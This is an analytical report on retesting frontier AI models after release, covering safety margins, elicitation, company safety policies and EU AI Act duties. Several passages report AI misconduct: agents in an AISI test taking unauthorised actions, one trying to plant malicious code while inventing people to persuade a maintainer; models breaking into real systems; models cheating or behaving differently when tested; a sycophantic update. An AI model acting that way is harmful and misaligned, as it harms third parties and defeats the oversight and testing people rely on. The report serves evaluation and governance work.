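The rules discussed so far assume that somebody decides to modify a model and eventually finishes. With continual learning, a model's weights would change as people used it. A coding assistant might learn a company's software over several months, whereas today's assistants must reread the relevant files for each task. Goemans and colleagues expect such models to have more current knowledge and adapt better to new situations and individual users.

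Hacker and Holweg also warn that a model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour. It might accidentally lose some of its safety training while learning something else, or malicious users might feed it harmful data. They cite Microsoft's Tay chatbot as an early warning, because its behaviour deteriorated quickly in response to its users.

If every customer's copy learned separately, a developer with a million customers would test one model at release and soon have a million different ones. It could save each copy's weights at intervals, retest a sample of the copies, and restore an earlier version of any that failed, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This would work only for copies on the developer's own servers.

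Current law only partly settles who is responsible for a model that keeps learning after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, any learning the provider carries out would count as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider would remain responsible for it. If a downloaded model learned on a user's own computer, the user would control the weights but would almost certainly never use a third of the original training compute, which is the guidelines' indicative threshold for treating someone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version.

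The EU's rules for high-risk systems come closer to dealing with this, because they let a provider describe future changes in its first assessment. Retraining that the provider planned and assessed in advance doesn't count as a substantial modification. Schnurr notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. A broad one would spare the provider from reassessing many later versions, even if retraining slightly changed how the system treated different groups of people.

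*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) proposes a way to test a plan of this kind. A provider of a high-risk system will have to declare the accuracy users can expect. The paper argues that if the provider regularly retrains the system, this figure should describe the training recipe instead of any single version, because testing one version doesn't show how the next will perform. For recipes like those it studied, a full audit takes only minutes to hours of computing.

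For continual learning, a developer could similarly run many copies of the model through simulated months of use, exposing some copies to hostile users, and report how often the copies became unsafe. The reliability of the result would depend on how well the simulation matched real use. A company that retrains a hiring tool every year knows roughly what the new data will look like, but the developer of a model that learns from the public doesn't, and some users may be trying to corrupt the model.

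## How pre-release tests allow for later gains

A developer can't try every future scaffold, computing budget and fine-tuning method before it releases a model. But it can test with the best methods available and then add a safety margin, an allowance for capability that the test missed or that will appear later. The margin should be at least as large as the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test showed and what other people can get the model to do. Nobody knows the size of that gap at release, so the developer has to estimate it.

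### From a threat to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of AI developers, describes how its members usually test for dangerous capabilities. They begin by choosing a threat and the people who might carry it out, such as novices trying to make a biological weapon. Experts then identify which missing skills currently hold such people back, and testers build tasks that require those skills. If novices fail mainly at laboratory work, for example, the tasks might test how well the model can guide someone through a protocol. A more expensive approach is to simulate a large part of the attack and compare how far people get with and without the model.

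Testers next try to draw out the model's full capabilities, which is called elicitation. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses, sometimes fine-tune it for the dangerous skill, and give it tools and a scaffold. They may also let it compute for longer or try several times. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, adds that testers should develop their prompts and scaffolds on separate tasks, because tuning them on the test itself can inflate the score.

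Testers then examine the failures. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to separate failures caused by a poor prompt or a faulty tool, which other people could easily fix, from those that reflect a real limit of the model. Finally, testers compare the result with a threshold, such as the performance of human experts on the same tasks.

The procedure so far covers only techniques that exist on the day of the test. To allow for later ones, the Forum's report suggests leaving "buffer room", treating the result as valid for only a limited time, or both.

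A developer can skip most of these steps for a model that scores lower on ordinary benchmarks than an older model it has already judged safe. This saves effort, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new model. If a new scaffold later makes the older model dangerous, the developer loses its reason for considering the weaker model safe.

### What a particular attacker could achieve

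In 2024, AISI said it was an open question how fully tests could bring out a model's capabilities, and that its own methods were still far short of what a well-motivated person could achieve. Testers have since moved towards the narrower question of what an attacker with a certain amount of skill, money and time could get from a model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing the amount of elicitation on this basis, taking into account what the attacker could use instead of the model.

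The kind of attacker a test assumes affects every part of it. For a novice, testers might use prompts from real beginners and publicly available tricks for avoiding refusals. For a well-funded group, they would need to try fine-tuning, custom scaffolds and large token budgets. An attacker who works for a year can also use everything that other people publish during that year, so a test aimed at patient attackers needs a larger margin than one aimed at people who will give up after a weekend.

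Reporting the cost of a success makes this kind of judgement easier. AISI has built a series of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. The hardest is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which almost any attacker could afford. But AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do with only the public version.

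### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model would help a small criminal gang break into company networks. The developer assumes the gang has one competent programmer, $5,000 for computing and a year. Testers write 100 tasks, and security experts judge that the gang would become a serious threat if the model could complete 60 of them. With the best scaffold then available, the model completes 46. The developer adds a margin of 10 to allow for later gains. Because the total of 56 is still below 60, it releases the model with its ordinary safeguards.

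Six months later, somebody publishes a better scaffold. The developer repeats the test, and the same model now completes 55 tasks.

| | At release | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46 | 55 |
| Safety margin | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 56 | 65 |
| Threshold | 60 | 60 |
| Decision | Ordinary safeguards | Stronger safeguards |

The original margin was large enough to cover this scaffold, since the score rose by 9 and is still below the threshold. But somebody may publish another improvement in the six months the gang has left. Adding even half the margin for those months would bring the total to 60, so if the developer applies the same rule again, it has to strengthen its safeguards, for instance by blocking more requests about hacking.

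Unless the developer repeats the test, it will keep relying on the score of 46 and the decision will not change. If it has already published the weights, it will be too late to add safeguards even if it does repeat the test.

The example also treats the first score as exact. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of those the gang might attempt, chance alone could easily make the score 10 points too low, using up the entire margin before anyone writes a new scaffold. A developer therefore needs one allowance for measurement error and another for techniques that its testers didn't try or that nobody has yet invented.

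### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge a margin only if they know how hard the testers tried. METR (2025) reports that its staff have contributed to two standards that could help. STREAM lists what companies should report to show that their tests were rigorous, and so far focuses on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside testing.

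Outside testers have also begun asking developers about things they can't check themselves. For GPT-5, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), this made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. METR also used AI to review the model's reasoning, which suggested that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose but revealed many cases of cheating. Relying on a developer's cooperation gives the developer some control over what the public learns. METR disclosed that it tested a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report.

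Developers don't always test the strongest setting they sell. OpenAI offered a "pro" version of GPT-5 that used extra parallel computation, but didn't repeat its safety tests on that version because it considered the standard version's results a strong proxy. That may be reasonable for some risks but could miss a lot for others, since extra attempts help much more on some tasks than on others.

OpenAI handled uncertainty more cautiously with GPT-6 Astra. Its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* reported that the company also restricted testing. Acting on what tests can't rule out leaves a margin without setting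 a number for it. By the September launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold "with the right tools and access". OpenAI applied the threshold to the model together with its tools, so better tools alone could in principle move a model past it.

### How long outside testers get, and which version

Under the EU's code of practice, outside testers should have at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers often get much less. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR had one week with GPT-4.5 but four weeks with GPT-5, which is roughly the code's minimum.

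Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or repeat runs that went wrong. In AISI's plans from 2024, the quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. Tests with custom elicitation take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests, which can include trials with human participants, take several weeks. A tester with one week will therefore do little of the work that narrows the elicitation gap, and a developer relying on the results needs a larger margin.

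How well testers can measure a model's capabilities also depends on their access to it. Many outside testers can only send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes with its reasoning. Charnock and colleagues note that testers who can fine-tune a model get a more reliable estimate of the most it can do, which is especially useful if users will later be able to fine-tune it. Deeper access also increases the risk that the developer's secrets will leak. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers or having testers work on site.

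Longer testing has a different problem, because the developer usually keeps training the model in the meantime. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training), and AISI tested a "pre-release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5. Some developers want to test a nearby checkpoint thoroughly and then use automated measurements to confirm that the final version hasn't changed much, but the Frontier Model Forum considers these methods unreliable so far. Testers may therefore have to choose between a week with a nearly final model and a month with a version that differs noticeably from the final one.

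Outside testing is also mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that AISI would not receive new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The US government had asked developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, but it had withdrawn that request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

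### When later tests changed the result

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest recent example. AISI tested it before deployment and then received a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates, even without a new release.

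Epoch AI also distinguishes between an early internal version of Mythos Preview and a much stronger one from April, which Anthropic gave to the organisations in its Project Glasswing. People who read the early version's test results could easily have underestimated the model those organisations received. In this case, though, the weights had changed, so either a safety margin or a test of the final version could have accounted for the difference.

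Better scaffolding can overturn a test result without any change to the model's weights. This happened within about a week on CORE-Bench Hard, when Carlini connected Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Code, though no release decision depended on that test.

Some later results agree with the earlier judgement. When METR tested GPT-5, it also considered whether modest further development of similar models would make them dangerous, and concluded that this was unlikely for the risks it studied. Because METR had stated this expectation in advance, it could check it against a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the new model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take humans about 162 minutes, which was close to the existing trend, and judged the model a low-risk improvement. But the estimate was uncertain, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and the check concerned a new model rather than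 an old one with better tools.

AISI's Zero Energy results came out in December 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's release. They supported OpenAI's judgement at release that the model had reached the Critical threshold. No developer in these cases moved a released model into a higher risk category because of a retest. That could mean release decisions have mostly been sound, or that few people retest old models for dangerous capabilities.

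### Why tests may miss the upper limit

A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model can't do. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that is still hard enough, FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

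AISI is running out of difficult tasks in its own set of short cyber challenges. Mythos Preview solved the six longest on every attempt, with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. Each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI keeps the token limit low and the scaffold simple because success rates would otherwise be too high for it to compare models. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. A low limit makes sense for tracking progress between models, but anyone who compares the same scores with a danger threshold needs a much larger margin.

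Very low scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Testers can't tell from a score of zero whether a model needs one small improvement to succeed or many. In 2024, AISI recommended giving credit for partial solutions or dividing hard tasks into stages, so that testers can see how close a model came.

Some models can also recognise when they are in a test and behave differently, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

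Finally, the tests can cause harm. To find out what a capable attacker could do, AISI used to give agents open internet access and switch off the filters developers use to block dangerous activity. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs of one test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

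AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most of its work. AISI had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reviewed how it designed them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the pause, so AISI could not have run its riskiest tests on that model in the weeks before release.

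Irregular paused some testing that summer as well. OpenAI reported that a misconfigured test had given its models access to the internet, and that the name of a fictional target happened to match a real website. One of the models broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

Tighter controls will probably make some tests less realistic. A real attacker can download any tool and look up anything online, while an agent in a restricted test can use only what the testers have allowed. AISI is trying to limit this loss of realism, but it will get harder to let testers do everything an attacker would as models become more dangerous. A larger margin could make up for some of the loss.

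### Is a margin enough?

There is a good case for testing a model carefully at release and adding a safety margin. The developer has a version of the model that rarely refuses, its own training methods, and staff who know the model better than anyone. If it uses these fully, many later discoveries by outsiders will only bring out abilities it has already measured. METR's 2024 experiment supports this, since further work on the scaffold added only 8 points once OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to follow instructions. METR proposed a safety margin to cover the remaining improvements, including those the developer might make before its next round of tests. The developer can also still withhold the model when it tests at release.

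But nobody has validated the size of the margin. METR called its results inconclusive and expected that substantial improvement was still possible. Its experiment also predates reasoning models. A margin of 10 points would have covered METR's result, but not the gaps of 28 and 44 points between scaffolds in the studies by Starace and by Nadgir and colleagues. Those gaps partly reflect unsuitable scaffolds, so they probably exaggerate the margin a good test needs. Neither study measured cyberattack or biology capabilities.

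Researchers could measure how often later improvement exceeds the original margin by keeping a set of older models and repeating the same unsaturated tests on them after six and twelve months with the newest scaffolds. Outside researchers would need continued access to models that developers have replaced. Charnock and colleagues also consider this access important for checking earlier results.

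## Retesting rules in companies' safety policies

Whether anyone retests a released model depends largely on its developer. Several developers have published safety policies specifying when they will assess a model, but Goemans and colleagues note that these policies focus on the period before deployment.

Companies' safety policies require stronger safeguards once a model crosses a threshold for a dangerous capability. A reassessment trigger is a condition that requires the company to assess a model again, such as growth in training compute, the end of a fixed period, a change in how the company offers the model, or evidence that the model has improved.

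A rule that requires retesting at fixed intervals works even if nobody has noticed a new technique. A rule that requires it only after the company makes its own changes doesn't cover a scaffold that an outsider writes. A rule that requires it when capability improves works only if somebody is already measuring capability, because otherwise the company won't know that a new assessment is due.

### Three policies compared

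The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| Company | Trigger | Deadline | What the company assesses | Released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Elapsed time | A report every 3 to 6 months | Capabilities, behaviour, safeguards and overall risk | All of them |
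| Anthropic | Public release of a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed | On release | Risks of that model | Only the new one |
| Anthropic | An internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | 30 days after Anthropic reaches that conclusion | Risks of that model | None |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model or agent, a significant change in how it offers an existing model, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain | Before deployment | Capabilities, using automated tests and sometimes deeper studies | Only if OpenAI changes the model or its deployment |
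| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | No fixed interval | Capabilities and remaining risk | Later versions, until Google retires the model or releases a more capable one |

Of the three companies, only Anthropic has a fixed timetable. Its Risk Reports must cover every model it has released to the public and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. But a new scaffold for an old model doesn't trigger an extra report. Each report describes the situation on a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may be published six months later. A technique that appears just after one report's cut-off date could therefore go unreported for about seven months.

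The reports don't have to contain new tests either. Anthropic must document its evaluations of each model, but for an old model it could meet that requirement by repeating the results from the model's release. It also expects to analyse similar models together. Older models can receive very little space, as in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. According to its contents list, the chapter on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend, starts on page 17 and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and another model, Model 2. The section on all other models starts on page 75, and an appendix follows on page 76. Concentrating on the newest models makes sense for misalignment, because Anthropic is most worried about capable systems with extensive access inside AI companies. It would make less sense for misuse, because outsiders have had the most time to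 improve the older models.

Under OpenAI's policy, new tools can trigger a new assessment, but only if OpenAI adds them. The policy's examples of triggers include significant new features, permission to fine-tune, and the release of a model's weights. The provision closest to covering a better scaffold built by somebody else is a promise to follow advances in elicitation and "reassess our evaluations as needed". OpenAI could keep that promise by improving its tests for the next model without running them on the models already in use.

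The policy also exempts deployments whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards already address. Once a model has the safeguards for the "High" level, OpenAI needn't assess it again unless it might reach "Critical". This sensibly saves effort as long as the safeguards work. Another exemption depends more on the original test. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model it judged to be below High, it will ordinarily add no safety measures unless it has reason to expect a significant increase in capability.

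In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. Under the framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. A much better scaffold could be one of those conditions. However, the framework says only that assessment after deployment "may" take place.

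Google DeepMind no longer has to assess later versions of a model once Google releases a more capable model. This assumes that attackers will switch to the newer model, but they may prefer the old one if its safeguards are weaker. In Hu and colleagues' experiments on repairing software, middling models from a year or more earlier gained more from a current scaffold than the strongest model did. Under Google's rule, assessments of such models could end just as outsiders find ways to improve them.

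### From multiples of compute to judgement

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required new tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning, tools and other techniques applied after training.

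The policy also called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models tested and the dangerous level. If effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, only a factor of 1.5 would remain for all other improvements. Davidson and colleagues roughly estimated that step-by-step prompting alone gave a factor of more than 9 on many tests, so the buffer could have been far too small if the testers hadn't already tried the common techniques.

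In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine the right size. Instead, testers had to match the effort they would expect from attackers and informally estimate how later research would affect the results.

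The other two companies also set numerical rules for retesting in their first frameworks but left them out of the later versions in the table. OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was better structured but "isn't much of a commitment". The critic mainly objected that OpenAI hadn't specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

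Anthropic removed its own compute trigger when it rewrote its policy in February 2026 and introduced Risk Reports. It also gave up a broader promise to keep the risks of its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the policy's rewrite replied to this kind of criticism in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which said that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the new reports but noted that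 they still relied largely on self-reporting. The Centre preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The main difference for retesting is that Anthropic must now publish an analysis, whereas the old trigger required its staff to carry out a comprehensive assessment. Outsiders can read and criticise the analysis, but it may rest on old tests. About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check could establish whether a report appeared on time, but it won't cover whether the tests in the report were good enough.

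In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was again rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had warned that Astra might be at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

The framework had anticipated an update before any model reached that level. But on 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as future work. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level.

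The first changes concerned models in training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also began monitoring all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. These measures address the danger that a model may do harm before release, but they don't set a timetable for retesting it afterward.

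There is also some doubt about who would do the retesting. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and monitor how close their models were to breaching them.

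A model's lifecycle continues after release, but the commitments include no interval for repeating an assessment and no event that would require one, so each company could decide for itself. All three policies in the table contain some provision for released models, but only Anthropic's requires the company to re-examine a model it hasn't changed.

The best-known dispute over these commitments concerned Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and about three weeks later published a model card with safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. If a company can dispute what its commitments required at release, it will be harder still to show that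 it has broken a promise to assess a model later if the promise set no deadline.

### What companies did

The most detailed account of a company missing its retesting rules is Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, which appears on a page about the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The latest tests at the time had finished three days after the three-month deadline, which Anthropic attributed to extra work on elicitation. Anthropic also found more serious gaps. Some tests had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers, and tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

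Anthropic thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking these omissions. But the omitted techniques were well known and of the kind the three-month rule was meant to cover, and a company could meet every deadline without trying them. This supports Anthropic's decision to allow more time for each round of tests, though it would also have been a reason to specify the minimum each round should include.

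OpenAI's treatment of new products has depended on how it classifies them. In April 2025 it offered GPT-4.1 to software developers without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that such reports are the industry's main tool for transparency. An update later that month that made GPT-4o sycophantic also fell outside the tests for severe risks. In July, however, OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied its High safeguards for biology as a precaution.

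Google gave extra computation similar attention in August 2025, when it published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. According to the card, Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, by contrast, relied on the standard version's results when it released the "pro" version of GPT-5. Both companies were deciding about their own products, so neither case shows what they would do if an outsider achieved a similar gain with an old model.

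Companies retest their safeguards more readily than their models' capabilities. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company also built an automated system to search for them. Anthropic compared the system with the outsiders' work on its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026, and judged that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding their combined ability. Such testing can find a new way past a filter within days, but it won't reveal that a model has become more dangerous in an area the filters don't cover.

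Anthropic has also changed a risk classification without retesting any particular model. One of its thresholds concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but that ruling this out required increasingly subjective judgements. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, although the policy didn't yet require one. It revised the threshold in April and again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define in practice.

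According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", rather than on what current models had done. A day earlier, it had concluded with some uncertainty that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the July version of the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress.

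This lets a company respond to rising capabilities without waiting for a test of one model to show them. But some of the policy's requirements still apply to individual models. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if it covers a model that crosses the research threshold. Because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without identifying a released model that crosses it, the policy doesn't make clear whether its next report will need that review.

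## Reassessment duties in the EU AI Act and its code of practice

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a code of practice that gives companies one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code goes further than the three companies' own policies in several respects. A company that follows it must reassess a model already on the market if it has good reason to think that new tools, extra inference compute or some other development has undermined its case for the model's safety. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

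### What the Act and the code require

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations falls into this class unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

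These duties continue after release. The Act doesn't include a timetable for repeating the tests, but the code of practice does. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, and its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Only the safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, concerns systemic risk.

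Companies that sign this chapter write two kinds of document. A Framework sets out the company's general procedures, much like the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. A Model Report explains why the company considers a particular model's risks acceptable. It must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

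### One model, many versions

The chapter applies to providers of models, not to companies that only build systems on top of them. But providers must consider how others will use a model. Their assessments should cover what they can reasonably foresee of the surrounding system's architecture, the software that people may connect to the model, and the computing resources available when it runs. A provider that sells only a bare model would therefore still have to consider what the model could do inside a coding agent.

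The code also defines "model" broadly. One model can have many versions, which may differ in their tools, fine-tuning or safeguards. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use.

A provider therefore can't satisfy the code by testing a version with its tools switched off. The "pro" version of GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't test separately, would count among that model's most advanced versions. OpenAI could still argue that the standard version's results were a good proxy, but it would have to defend that argument to the AI Office.

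### Tests and monitoring after release

Before release, a provider must complete a full assessment, in which it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Its tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means matching the skill of the attackers it is worried about and the tools and scaffolds it expects people to use.

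After release, the provider runs lighter tests, such as automated question sets, at trigger points it chooses. These can depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access, inference compute or the tools available to the model. For example, a provider might run a set of hacking tasks every three months and whenever it doubles the number of tokens that customers can use. It must describe and justify its triggers in its Framework. If a lighter test gives a worrying result, the provider must investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

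The provider must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means gathering information about a released model's capabilities, behaviour and effects. The code lists eleven example methods, including collecting feedback from users, paying for reports of flaws, supporting public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, malware and online forums. The provider must take these examples into account but doesn't have to use all of them. If the provider uses the model in its own products, it must monitor the model there too.

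Monitoring continues until the provider withdraws the model from the market, which is longer than under Google DeepMind's own policy. But for an open-weight model, the duty could end when the provider stops offering the weights, even if thousands of people still have copies.

Outside researchers help with this monitoring. A provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider can't retaliate against researchers who follow its rules for responsible disclosure, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A researcher with this access could test a released model with a new scaffold even if the provider hadn't thought to. The code doesn't specify how many evaluators are adequate,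 and the provider sets the criteria for choosing them.

### The margin and the conditions attached to it

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a provider defines tiers based mainly on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then compares the test results with the tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin must allow for people getting around the safeguards and for several kinds of error, including "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and tests that failed to bring out what the model could already do.

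The code gives no number or formula for the margin. Researchers predict later gains so poorly that any fixed number would have been hard to defend. But providers must describe their margin in the Model Report, so the AI Office can at least compare margins across companies.

The provider must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. This could be the code's most useful tool for dealing with later capability gains, because the provider must commit to the conditions before anything has gone wrong. A precise condition might be that a public scaffold lets the model complete 55 of the provider's 100 hacking tasks. Anyone at the AI Office with the report could then check whether that had happened. A vague condition, such as "significant advances in elicitation", would let the provider decide almost entirely for itself whether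 it had been met, and the code doesn't prevent a provider from writing one.

The Model Report must also describe, in general terms, the techniques the provider plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months. The AI Office can therefore learn about some improvements before customers do, but it won't learn about improvements that outsiders are planning.

### When a provider must update its report

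A provider must update a Model Report when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, behaviour or access to tools have changed materially, for example through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
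- People are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Testing methods have improved materially, or something else suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

The second and fifth grounds cover most of the sources of post-release capability gains that Goemans and colleagues describe. An update requires a full assessment, but the provider can reuse parts of the earlier one that are still appropriate.

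Under a separate rule, each provider must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, even if nobody has found a problem. A provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged acceptable.

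| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Complete a full assessment and send the AI Office a Model Report | By the release date |
| The provider's own change to a model undermines the safety case | Complete a full assessment and update the report | Before offering the change |
| Some other development undermines the safety case | Complete a full assessment and update the report | Within a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of it |
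| Six months pass, for one of the provider's most capable models | Send an updated report | Six months after the last one, unless an exception applies |
| The provider approves an updated report | Send it to the AI Office | Five business days |
| The model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | Send an initial incident report | Five days after learning of the model's involvement |

The AI Office can let a provider acting in good faith send a new or updated report up to 15 business days late. The provider must then submit an interim report straight away, with its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

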